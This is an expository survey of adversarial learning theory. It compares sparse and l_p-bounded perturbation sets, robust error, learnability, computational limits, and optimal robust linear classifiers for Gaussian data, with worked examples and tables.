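# Sparse and l_p-bounded perturbations in adversarial learning theory: which robustness each allows

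## What a perturbation set is and what theory asks about it

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. The input is a list of d numbers, called coordinates, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a row of ones and zeros recording which features a software file has. The label comes from a short list, often just two options such as "malware" and "harmless". An adversarial example is an input that an opponent has altered so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have studied such alterations for more than two decades (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*). The subject drew wide attention from 2013 onward, when work on image classification showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier err.

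Adversarial learning theory is the mathematical study of what any classifier, or any method of training one, can achieve against an opponent of this kind. What is achievable depends on which alterations the opponent may make. Most of the theory limits either the total size of the change or the number of coordinates that change.

### Perturbation sets and robust error

For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) is the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, require only that U(x) be nonempty. The adversary alters the inputs given to the classifier after training, not the training examples. If U(x) contains only x, the problem is ordinary classification. Enlarging U(x) at every x makes the adversary stronger.

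The robust error of a classifier h is the probability, over a random labelled input (x, y), that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x). A single misclassified point in U(x) counts as a full error on x, however rare such points are in the set. Unless stated otherwise, the correct label of an altered input is y, the label of the original. Some papers instead compare the classifier's output with the true label of the altered input, which makes a difference only when a permitted change can alter the true label.

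### Balls and sparse sets

Let δ be the change, so that the altered input is x + δ. For any p above 0, the l_p ball of radius ε contains all changes with

(|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

With p = 2, the left side is Euclidean length, and with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = ∞, no coordinate may change by more than ε. Values of p below 1 are also allowed, but then the expression is not a norm and the ball is not convex.

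The sparse set of budget k contains all perturbations δ that alter at most k coordinates, by any amount. It is usually called the l_0 ball because the sum of the |δ_i|^p tends to the number of altered coordinates as p shrinks to 0. Many real inputs, such as pixel values, have a fixed range. A capped sparse set also requires the perturbed input to stay within such a range, or limits how far each altered coordinate may move.

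Two changes to a four-coordinate input, with the same sum of absolute changes, illustrate how p prices concentration against spread:

| Measure of size | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of coordinates altered | 1 | 4 |
| p = ½ | 1 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 2 | 1 | ½ |
| p = ∞ | 1 | ¼ |

An l_p ball with large p lets an adversary change every coordinate slightly. The standard example is an image in which every pixel may change by a small amount, which is how Hanneke and Shaeiri introduce the l_∞ ball. The sparse set models an adversary who leaves most of the input alone but can change the rest arbitrarily. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) lists language processing, malware detection and physical attacks on object detectors as applications. Examples of such changes are a swapped word,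 a few added file features and a patch stuck on a road sign. Neither family fully describes the changes that people overlook. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter most of its coordinates, some of them a lot, and a viewer would hardly notice.

To see the difference in the plane, take the classifier that outputs + when x_1 + x_2 > 0 and − otherwise. Its boundary is a diagonal line through the origin. The point (2, 1) has correct label + and coordinate sum 3. Suppose the adversary may move it by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. The most damaging move is perpendicular to the boundary and lowers the sum by √2, about 1.41. The sum is then about 1.59, so the output stays +. Changing it would take a move of at least 3/√2, about 2.12.

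If the adversary can instead change one coordinate by any amount, it can replace (2, 1) with (−2, 1). The sum becomes −1, and the answer flips. Being farther from the line doesn't help, because the adversary can change (2000, 1000) to (−2000, 1000), whose sum is also negative.

Whether the sparse or the Euclidean adversary is stronger depends on the classifier and the data. Suppose a classifier answers with the majority sign of three coordinates, and the point is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), again with correct label +. A sparse adversary that can change only one coordinate leaves two positive signs, so the answer stays correct. But a move of Euclidean length 0.15, split evenly between two coordinates, can push both below zero and flip the majority.

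### Four questions

Claims about robustness tend to run together four different questions.

- Does any robust classifier exist for the distribution the data come from?
- If one exists, how many examples must a learner see in order to find one?
- Can the learner find it in a feasible amount of computing time?
- Does a known attack succeed against some classifier that people have already trained?

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives four mutually exclusive explanations for why every classification algorithm then known was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. A successful attack is compatible with all four, so we cannot tell which is right from broken defences alone, however many there are.

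### Existence

The optimal robust error of a distribution is the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on it. It depends only on the distribution and the perturbation set.

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely inputs with ten coordinates each, all zeros (label −) and all ones (label +). Under an l_∞ ball of radius 0.4, the two perturbation sets are disjoint, so a classifier can label both correctly. At radius 0.5, both sets contain the input whose coordinates all equal 0.5. Whichever label the classifier gives that input, it makes a robust error on one of the two originals, so the optimal robust error rises from 0 to ½. For sparse perturbations, the same rise occurs at a budget of five coordinates, because changing five coordinates of each original can produce the same input with five zeros and five ones.

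*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns this observation into an exact formula for two classes. On a finite sample with equally many inputs in each class, the optimal robust error depends on how many pairs can be formed from opposite-class inputs whose perturbation sets overlap, with no input used twice. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair, and the best classifier's total number of errors equals the maximum number of pairs. If at most 500 such pairs can be formed from 2,000 inputs of each class, the optimal robust error on the sample is 500 out of 4,000, or 12.5 percent. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to more than two classes, where conflicts can involve several inputs at once.

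In practice, learners choose from a restricted family called the hypothesis class, such as linear rules or neural networks of a given design. The best-in-class robust error is the lowest robust error that any member of this class can reach. It is never lower than the optimal robust error, so *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) recommends the optimum over all classifiers as a benchmark for trained models. The gap between the two errors can be wide. In the three-coordinate example, a sparse adversary with a budget of one defeats every linear rule that uses the input at all, but not the rule that takes the majority of signs.

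### Learning from examples

The existence of a good classifier does not help a learner who sees only m training examples and has to guess the rest. The number of examples it needs depends on how rich the hypothesis class is. The standard measure of this is the VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold on a number line labels points + at and above some cut-off and − below it. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold can label the left of two points + and the right one −, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. For straight lines in the plane it is 3. In ordinary classification, a class is learnable from a finite sample, for every distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

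Theorems about learning come in two settings. In the realizable setting some hypothesis in the class has zero robust error, and the learner must get close to zero. In the agnostic setting nobody assumes this, and the learner must get close to the best-in-class robust error, whatever that is. The perturbation set helps decide which setting applies. Put a − at 0 and a + at 1 on the number line. If each may move by 0.4, a cut-off at 0.5 is right on every altered input, and the problem is realizable. If each may move by 0.6, every threshold fails on at least one of the two. (García Trillos and García Trillos use "agnostic" in another sense, for a learner free to pick any classifier at all.)

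The most direct way to learn is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses the hypothesis that makes the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Suppose the sample has − at 0 and 1, and + at 3 and 4, and the adversary can move each input by up to 0.5. Every cut-off above 1 and up to 3 fits the unaltered sample, but a cut-off of 1.1 misclassifies the input at 1 if the adversary moves it to 1.2. RERM accepts only cut-offs above 1.5 and up to 2.5. Adversarial training, the common practice of fitting a network to altered copies of its training examples, is a heuristic for RERM, as Montasser (2026) explains in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*.

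RERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always returns a member of the class. An improper learner may return a predictor outside the class, though its error is still compared with that of the best member. For example, when the class consists of lines in the plane, an improper learner may return the majority vote of three lines, whose boundary can have corners. Proper learners are enough for ordinary classification, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that robust learning sometimes requires an improper one.

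Their construction starts from a class of four hypotheses. Take two inputs a and b, both labelled +, with perturbation sets that do not overlap. The first hypothesis labels every point +. The second labels a single point in a's perturbation set −, the third a single point in b's, and the fourth one point in each. These exceptional points are all distinct. Since no two hypotheses share an exceptional point, the class cannot label any two points in all four ways, and its VC dimension is 1. Yet the robust errors on a and b take every possible pattern: neither, a only, b only, both.

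With more inputs, the number of error patterns grows without limit while the VC dimension stays at 1. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes into one that contains a perfectly robust hypothesis, but no proper learner is guaranteed to come close to it, however many examples it sees. Improper learners are not subject to this limit. The one in Montasser's 2026 paper runs RERM on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote.

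### Computing time

An algorithm may need few examples and still take too long to run. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which a simple linear rule does well on unaltered inputs and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a classifier robust to l_2 or l_∞ changes. They proved that finding a robust classifier takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, work this way. The proof does not cover nearest-neighbour methods, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for them too.

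A second construction, which they devised with Yin Tat Lee, is easier to picture and works with changed bits. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes it. Each input is a string of bits whose first bit reveals the label. The remaining bits are truly random in one class and come from a pseudorandom generator in the other. The generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one without the generator's secret key. Reading the first bit classifies unaltered inputs perfectly. An adversary who can change one bit overwrites it, so the classifier must tell the pseudorandom bits from random ones. This can be done efficiently with the key, so an efficient robust classifier exists, but a learner without the key has no efficient way to find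 it.

Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that this classifier is efficient only if the number of altered bits stays constant as the strings grow. Using error-correcting codes, they built tasks that have efficient classifiers robust to changes in an eighth of the bits, but learning such a classifier is infeasible if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). They also gave tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run.

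Degwekar and colleagues doubt that any task outside cryptography has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn. They proved that any such task would yield a one-way function, and they would be surprised if classifying photographs did. Their proof uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", under which a single efficient adversary must defeat every efficient learner, so the result doesn't rule out milder kinds of difficulty. Computational hardness could explain why image classifiers are fragile, but nobody has established that it does.

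### What an attack measures

An attack is a procedure that searches U(x) for an input on which a given classifier errs. If it succeeds on 300 of 1,000 test inputs, the classifier's robust error on those 1,000 inputs is at least 30 percent. It could be as high as 100 percent, because the search may have missed inputs that cause errors in the other 700 cases. Attack results therefore give a lower bound on robust error, and only for the classifier attacked. An upper bound requires an argument that covers every permitted change.

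Adversarial examples may exist even when an attack fails to find them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier that small l_0 changes can fool, though attackers with limited computing power are much less likely to find those changes than unlimited attackers. But according to *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), an attacker can find adversarial examples in polynomial time whenever the input's coordinates vary independently and the attacker's budget is the number of coordinates it may change.

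The optimal robust error is also a lower bound on a classifier's robust error, but it applies to every classifier and involves no search for mistakes. Bhagoji and colleagues took images of two classes from each of three standard datasets, computed the optimal robust error of the sample under l_2 perturbations, and compared it with the error of adversarially trained networks under a gradient-based attack. At larger radii, the networks' error was clearly higher than the optimum. A stronger attack could only raise the networks' measured error, so the true gap is at least as wide as the reported one.

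## The shapes of l_p balls and sparse perturbation sets

A change δ has a size for every value of p, and each of these sizes limits the others. Write ‖δ‖_p for the size that an l_p ball limits. For any p < q,

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) ‖δ‖_q,

where 1/q is 0 if q = ∞. To prove the left inequality for finite q, rescale δ so that ‖δ‖_p = 1. No |δ_i| then exceeds 1, so |δ_i|^q is at most |δ_i|^p, and the sum of the q-th powers is at most 1. The right inequality holds because the average (Σ|δ_i|^p / d)^(1/p) never falls as p rises. The left is an equality when only one coordinate changes, and the right when all d coordinates change by the same amount.

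### Which balls contain which

At equal radius, the balls grow with p: the l_1 ball lies inside the l_2 ball, which lies inside the l_∞ ball. For an l_p ball to contain an l_q ball with q larger than p, its radius must be at least d^(1/p − 1/q) times as large. Between these extremes neither ball contains the other. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, call this the non-trivial case, and it requires

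ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) ε_q.

In high dimensions the range is wide. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three channels per pixel, so d = 3,072. Suppose each coordinate lies in [0,1], and compare a slight change to the whole image with a complete change to 20 pixels:

| Change | Coordinates altered | l_∞ size | l_2 size | l_1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in every coordinate | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
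| 1 in all channels of 20 pixels | 60 | 1 | 7.7 | 60 |

A coordinate can only move by 1 if it starts at 0 or 1, so the second row is an extreme case. The l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes the second change, and the sparse set of budget 60 excludes the first, so neither set contains the other. Which change is larger depends on p. The second change, to 20 pixels, is more than four times as large as the first in l_2, but the first is 60 percent larger in l_1.

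Choosing a ball big enough to cover both kinds of change has a drawback. An l_2 ball that contains the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74, which also lets the adversary turn one black pixel white, a change of length √3, or about 1.73.

Croce and Hein tested whether the regions where the balls do not overlap matter in practice. They attacked normally trained networks within an l_1 ball and an l_∞ ball, neither of which contained the other. Every adversarial example they found in one ball lay outside the other.

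### Values of p between 0 and 1

Below p = 1, ‖δ‖_p is not a norm because the size of a sum can exceed the sum of the sizes. At p = ½, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size (1 + 1)² = 4. The ball isn't convex either, since the midpoint of these two changes, (½, ½), has size 2 and lies outside the ball of radius 1 that contains both. In the plane, the ball is a four-pointed star with sides that curve inward.

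For 0 < p < 1, the convex hull of the l_p ball of radius ε, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the l_1 ball of the same radius. The l_p ball lies inside the l_1 ball because ‖δ‖_1 ≤ ‖δ‖_p. The l_p ball also contains the corners of the l_1 ball, which are the changes that move a single coordinate by ε, and every other point of the l_1 ball is a weighted average of these corners.

Without the outer power 1/p, the sum Σ|δ_i|^p does obey the triangle inequality. Levine and Feizi (2022) use this sum in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional $\ell_p$ Threat Models*. At p = ½, changing a coordinate by 1 adds 1 to the sum, and changing it by 0.01 adds 0.1. The smaller change would add 0.01 at p = 1, and a full 1 if the sum were replaced by the number of coordinates altered. Levine and Feizi therefore describe these models as "soft" versions of l_0, in which an attacker who overwrites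 some pixels can also change others slightly, and each slight change adds less to the sum than an overwrite. They suggest this may suit physical attacks, though they knew of no attacks in practice that used p below 1.

Radii for small p can look deceptively large. A perturbation that changes n coordinates by 1 each has size n² at p = ½ and n³ at p = ⅓. The largest radii for which Levine and Feizi tabulate guarantees on 32 by 32 colour images are 80 at p = ½ and 720 at p = ⅓. Either radius is enough to change eight coordinates completely, but not quite nine.

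The limit of the l_p ball as p shrinks to 0 depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose first that we fix the radius ε. A change to one coordinate has size |δ_i| at every p, but the size of any change to two or more coordinates grows without bound as p shrinks. For example, (½, ½) has size 1 at p = 1, size 2 at p = ½ and size 512 at p = 0.1. In the limit, the ball contains only changes of at most ε to a single coordinate. These form d line segments crossing at the origin.

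Now suppose we fix the bound on the sum, Σ|δ_i|^p ≤ k. As p tends to 0, the sum tends to the number of altered coordinates. For inputs in [0,1] it never exceeds that number, so the limit is the sparse set of budget k restricted to that range. For unbounded inputs, the sum can exceed k even when only k coordinates change, but a bound of k + ½ still gives the sparse set in the limit. A bound of k corresponds to a radius of k^(1/p), which grows as p falls if k is above one. For k = 20, the radius is 400 at p = ½ and about 10^13 at p = 0.1.

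### Sparse sets

The sparse set of budget k is a union of coordinate subspaces, one for each choice of k coordinates. In three dimensions, a budget of one gives the three axes, and a budget of two gives the three planes through pairs of axes. The number of subspaces grows very fast. A 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image with k = 20 has about 5 × 10^41 of them.

For k below d, the sparse set has zero volume, as a plane does in space, so no l_p ball of positive radius fits inside it, and random noise added to every coordinate almost never lands in it. The set is also unbounded, because each of its subspaces extends forever, so no l_p ball contains it.

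The set of perturbations that alter at most k coordinates, with no cap on their size, is not convex when k is less than the dimension. Its convex hull is the whole space, even at k = 1. In the plane, for example, (3, 5) is the average of (6, 0) and (0, 10), which each alter one coordinate. Any perturbation in any dimension is likewise an average of one-coordinate perturbations, so replacing the uncapped sparse set with its convex hull removes every restriction on the adversary.

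### The capped sparse set

A cap of ε on the change in each coordinate makes the hull useful. Kim, Tawarmalani and Richard (2019), in *Convexification of Permutation-Invariant Sets and an Application to Sparse PCA*, prove that the convex hull of the capped set contains exactly the changes with

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε and ‖δ‖_1 ≤ kε.

The hull is the intersection of an l_∞ ball and an l_1 ball. When k = 1, the l_∞ condition is redundant and the hull is the l_1 ball of radius ε. When k = d, the l_1 condition is redundant and the hull is the l_∞ ball.

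Every capped sparse change meets both conditions. For the converse, it is enough to check the corners of the intersection, since a bounded polytope is the convex hull of its corners. Take ε = 1. If two coordinates of a point have absolute values strictly between 0 and 1, we can raise one absolute value and lower the other by the same small amount, or do the reverse, without leaving the set. The point can therefore move both ways along a line, so it is not a corner. If exactly one coordinate has such an absolute value, the sum of absolute values is not a whole number, so it is strictly below k. That coordinate can then move both ways on its own, and again the point is not a corner. Every coordinate of a corner is therefore 0, 1 or −1, with at most k of them nonzero, so every corner is a capped sparse change.

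In three dimensions with ε = 1, a budget of one gives an octahedron, and a budget of three gives a cube. A budget of two gives a cube with its eight corners cut off, with the cuts meeting at the midpoints of the cube's edges.

The hull contains many changes that are not sparse. For the 32 by 32 colour image with k = 60 and ε = 1, it includes a change of 60/3,072, or almost 5/255, in every coordinate. Robust optimization, the study of decisions that must still work when their data vary, uses the same polytope. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) calls it a "cardinality constrained" set, although its members can alter every coordinate.

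An l_1 ball with a cap on each coordinate has the same shape. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limit the l_1 size of a change to an image to B and the change in each coordinate to c. Setting c = 1 gives the plain l_1 model, since no coordinate in [0,1] can change by more than 1. With B = 4, the adversary can use all of B on four coordinates if c = 1, but must spread it over about 32 if c = 32/255. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network that they tested, the attack kept at least 95 percent of its success under some cap of 32/255 or less. On these networks, l_1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes but can mostly succeed without doing so. Results varied more on networks trained against attacks.

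The range of the input complicates the hull, because a coordinate at 0.2 can fall by only 0.2 but can rise by 0.8. If the range is the only limit on each change, the hull can be described by measuring each change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction and requiring the fractions to sum to at most k. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, describe the hull as the intersection of a box with an "asymmetrically scaled" polytope resembling an l_1 ball. In high dimensions the box removes almost none of the polytope's volume, yet they obtained much tighter bounds on a network's output from the hull than from the polytope alone. The symmetric case suggests why, since an l_1 ball of radius kε has spikes that reach kε along each axis, k times farther than any coordinate may move. These spikes have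 little volume but can largely determine the worst case.

### The worst-case linear change

A linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b. The most an adversary can increase this sum is the largest value of w·δ over the permitted perturbations δ.

In the l_∞ ball, the adversary moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that helps, for a total of ε Σ|w_i|. For 1 < p < ∞, it should divide its effort so that the last bit spent on each coordinate brings the same return. The return is proportional to |w_i| and the cost to |δ_i|^(p−1), so |δ_i| should be proportional to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)). Substituting this gives

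ε ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. At p = 2 both norms are Euclidean, and the best perturbation points along w. As p falls towards 1, the best perturbation concentrates on the coordinate with the largest |w_i|, and at p = 1 the maximum is ε times that |w_i|.

The worst-case change in a weighted sum is the same for all l_p balls of a given radius with p between 0 and 1. Averaging several perturbations never changes the sum by more than the most effective one does, so a set and its convex hull have the same worst-case change. The convex hull of each of these balls is the l_1 ball of the same radius. For the capped sparse set, each altered coordinate adds at most ε|w_i|, so the adversary picks the k coordinates with the largest |w_i|. Without a cap, the change is unbounded whenever any weight is nonzero.

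The table gives the values for w = (3, −2, 1, 1) and ε = 1.

| Perturbation set | Worst-case linear change | Value | Change that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ ball | ε × sum of absolute weights | 7 | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| l_2 ball | ε × Euclidean length of w | 3.87 | (0.77, −0.52, 0.26, 0.26) |
| l_p ball, p ≤ 1 | ε × largest absolute weight | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Capped sparse set, k = 2 | ε × sum of k largest absolute weights | 5 | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
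| Uncapped sparse set, k ≥ 1 | infinite | ∞ | none |

The l_p distance from x to the boundary of a linear rule is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. For the earlier point (2, 1) and rule x_1 + x_2 > 0, the distance is 1.5 in l_∞, 2.12 in l_2 and 3 in l_1. The robust error of linear rules depends on these distances.

The budget k need not be a whole number if we work with the hull. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a work on structural engineering, gives a formula for the hull that covers any k. With ε = 1, the worst-case linear change is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of kt plus the total by which the absolute weights exceed t. In the example with k = 2, the best threshold is 2, which gives 4 + 1 = 5, as in the table. At k = 2.5 the change is 5.5, which adds half of the third-largest weight.

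*Sparse Prediction with the $k$-Support Norm* (2012) caps the Euclidean length of the whole sparse change instead of the size of each coordinate. The worst-case change in a linear score is then ε times the Euclidean length of the k largest weights, or √13 ≈ 3.61 in the example. As k rises from 1 to d, the convex hull of the allowed changes grows from the l_1 ball to the l_2 ball, so it never reaches the l_∞ ball.

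For linear constraints, guarding against a capped sparse set is the same as guarding against its convex hull. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) describes this equivalence for plans whose coefficients may deviate. The equivalence can fail for other classifiers. The earlier majority-of-three rule at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) keeps its answer under any change to one coordinate. But with k = 1 and a cap of 0.3, the hull is the l_1 ball of radius 0.3, which contains the perturbation (−0.15, −0.15, 0), and this flips the answer. Robustness to the hull still implies robustness to the sparse set.

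### Why no radius makes two models equally strong

On a 32 by 32 colour image, the l_2 radius that makes an adversary as strong as the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 depends on the classifier. For a linear rule with weights w, the two worst-case changes in output are equal when the l_2 radius is (8/255) × ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2. The ratio of norms ranges from 1, when all the weight is on one coordinate, to √3,072, about 55, when the weights are equal in magnitude, so the matching radius ranges from 0.031 to 1.74.

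Even with a compromise l_2 radius such as 0.5, the l_2 adversary is about 16 times as strong as the l_∞ adversary against the one-coordinate rule, but only about 0.29 times as strong against the equal-weight rule.

The comparison also depends on the classifier for sparse sets. If each coordinate can change by at most 1, the sparse adversary must alter about 96 coordinates to match the l_∞ ball against a classifier with equal weights. Against a classifier that uses only one coordinate, altering that coordinate alone shifts the sum 32 times as far as the l_∞ adversary can. The sets cannot be matched by volume because the sparse set has zero volume. Any claim that two threat models are equally strong must therefore specify the classifiers or the data for which it holds.

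### Counting pixels instead of coordinates

Work on images often sets the budget in pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on proving that neural networks are robust, counts a pixel once, however many of its colour channels the adversary changes. On a colour image, a budget of 20 pixels permits changes to 60 coordinates, but they must all lie within the same 20 pixels. This budget is looser than one of 20 coordinates but stricter than one of 60 coordinates, which would also let the adversary change the red channel of 60 different pixels.

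The worst-case linear change is now the sum of the k largest pixel contributions, where a pixel's contribution is the total gain possible from its channels. Suppose one pixel has channel weights (3, 3, 3), another has (5, 0, 0), and each channel may move by at most 1. An adversary who can alter one coordinate chooses the one with weight 5 and gains 5. An adversary who can alter one pixel chooses the first and gains 9, and one who can alter any three coordinates gains 5 + 3 + 3 = 11.

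The hull also changes. With a cap of ε on each channel, the l_1 condition now requires the largest channel changes in each pixel to sum to at most kε across pixels, instead of summing all the channel changes. Once one channel of a pixel has changed, the other two can change by as much without increasing the sum.

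## Linear classifiers and the robustness achievable against l_p balls

In one standard model of the data, the optimal robust error has an exact formula for every l_p ball with p ≥ 1. The labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally likely, and inputs with label y are normally distributed with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The classifier's designer knows μ and Σ, so the formula concerns which robust classifiers exist, not how many examples it takes to find one.

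Φ̄(t) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. It equals 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.16 at t = 1 and about 0.023 at t = 2. When there is no adversary and Σ is the identity, the best classifier outputs the sign of μ·x, and its error is Φ̄(‖μ‖_2).

### The robust error of a linear rule

Take the rule that outputs the sign of w·x. On + inputs, w·x is normal with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The adversary can lower it by at most the worst-case linear change, ε‖w‖_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the answer stays correct exactly when w·x is larger than that. The − inputs mirror the + inputs, so the robust error of the rule is

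Φ̄( (w·μ − ε‖w‖_q) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

The adversary reduces the signal w·μ but does not change the noise. If w = μ, the reduced signal is ‖μ‖_2² − ε‖μ‖_q. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) bounds the ordinary error of adversarially trained linear rules in terms of a similar expression, ‖μ‖_2² − 4ε‖μ‖_q. The bound allows noise that is not normal, provided its tails are about as light as a normal distribution's, and a small share of wrong training labels.

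### The best linear rule

Let Σ be the identity. Rescaling w does not change the rule, so we can take w to have length 1 and look for the w that maximizes w·μ − ε‖w‖_q. For any z in the l_p ball, w·z is at most ε‖w‖_q, so

w·μ − ε‖w‖_q ≤ w·(μ − z) ≤ ‖μ − z‖_2.

No rule can therefore score more than the distance from μ to the nearest point of the ball, z*. If μ lies outside the ball, the rule whose w points from z* towards μ reaches this limit. Consider the plane through z* perpendicular to w. Because the ball is convex, no part of it lies on the same side of this plane as μ, so no point of the ball has a larger w·z than z*. Hence w·z* = ε‖w‖_q, and both inequalities become equalities.

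Finding the best linear rule is thus the same as finding the perturbation z* in the ball that brings μ − z* as close to zero as possible. The best weights are μ − z*, and the robust error is Φ̄(‖μ − z*‖_2). If the ball contains μ, then z* = μ and the error is ½.

For a general covariance Σ, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) replaces the Euclidean length of v, both in choosing z* and in computing the error. A shift then counts for more in directions where the data vary less. The best weights become Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), a form of the result in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020).

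### Why no other classifier does better

Suppose the adversary ignores the classifier, subtracts z* from every + input and adds z* to every − input. The classes are then normal with means μ − z* and −(μ − z*). When Σ is the identity, no method can tell them apart with an error below Φ̄(‖μ − z*‖_2). Every classifier, linear or not, therefore has at least this robust error, and the linear rule above attains it.

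Bhagoji and colleagues proved this using optimal transport, the theory of how best to match one distribution to another. Here the best matching of + inputs to − inputs has the smallest fraction of pairs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. That fraction equals 1 minus twice the optimal robust error, which extends the pair-counting formula for finite samples to continuous data. Any matching therefore gives an upper bound on the smallest fraction and a lower bound on the error. Their matching shifts both classes as above and pairs inputs that land on the same spot. The two shifted bell curves share 2Φ̄(‖μ − z*‖_2) of their mass, so the optimal robust error is at least Φ̄(‖μ − z*‖_2). A linear rule achieves this error, so the bound is exact.

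The best robust rule is thus the ordinary best rule for the shifted data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport and suggests, based on its formulas, that practitioners should use normal training on adversarially augmented data instead of adversarial training on normal data.

The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues requires equally likely classes with the same covariance. The set of permitted changes must be closed, convex and symmetric about zero, and every point must lie in some multiple of it. Every l_p ball with p ≥ 1 meets these conditions, but l_p balls with p below 1 and sparse sets with k below d are not convex.

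*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) allows unequal classes but covers a narrower range of norms. It proves that a linear rule is optimal for l_2 balls of radius below ‖μ‖_2 when the covariance is a multiple of the identity, and it extends this to some other covariances. The proof uses Gaussian isoperimetry, which says that among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when we add every point within distance ε of it. A classifier makes robust errors on exactly its misclassified region enlarged in this way, so flat boundaries are the most robust.

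When the classes differ in size, the best robust rule differs from the best ordinary rule even in l_2. In one of their examples, ‖μ‖_2 = 1, ε = 0.5 and the + class makes up 20 percent of the data. The best ordinary rule predicts + when μ·x exceeds 0.69, and the best robust rule when it exceeds 1.39. The ordinary rule's error works out to 11.2 percent on unaltered inputs and 20.8 percent under attack, and the robust rule's to 13.7 and 18.6 percent. Under attack, the ordinary rule is therefore slightly worse than always predicting −, which has an error of 20 percent in both cases.

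Less is known about three classes. Dobriban and colleagues place three normal distributions along a line and conjecture that the best robust classifier either divides space into three parts with two parallel boundaries or drops the middle class. They prove this when the middle class is rare enough, and also within a large family of classifiers that includes many nonlinear ones. Dropping the middle class can help because if its region is less than 2ε wide, a perturbation of size ε can push any input out of it. A slight change in the class proportions can switch the best classifier from one arrangement to the other.

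### How the norm shapes the weights

The nearest point z* depends on p, and so do the best weights. Let Σ be the identity again, with equally likely classes.

- In an l_2 ball, z* lies on the line from zero to μ. The best weights keep the direction of μ, so the ordinary best rule is also the most robust one at every radius below ‖μ‖_2.
- In an l_∞ ball, the adversary can move every coordinate of μ towards zero by ε. Coordinates of μ smaller than ε get no weight, and the others lose ε.
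- In an l_1 ball, cutting the largest coordinates brings μ closest to zero. The best weights follow μ up to a common ceiling, which is set so that the cuts add up to ε.

An example shows how much the answers can differ. Let μ have 101 coordinates, the first equal to 2 and the other hundred equal to 0.2. The table compares three linear rules on unaltered inputs, on inputs perturbed within an l_∞ ball of radius 0.2, and on inputs perturbed within an l_1 ball of radius 2.

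| Rule | Unaltered | l_∞, radius 0.2 | l_1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights equal to μ | 0.2% | 10.2% | 7.9% |
| First coordinate only | 2.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 1.4% | 42.9% | 2.3% |

Each rule is optimal among all classifiers for one column. The hundred weak coordinates together carry as much signal as the strong one, but the l_∞ adversary can erase them all at once. The l_1 adversary can erase the strong coordinate, but doing so uses its entire budget.

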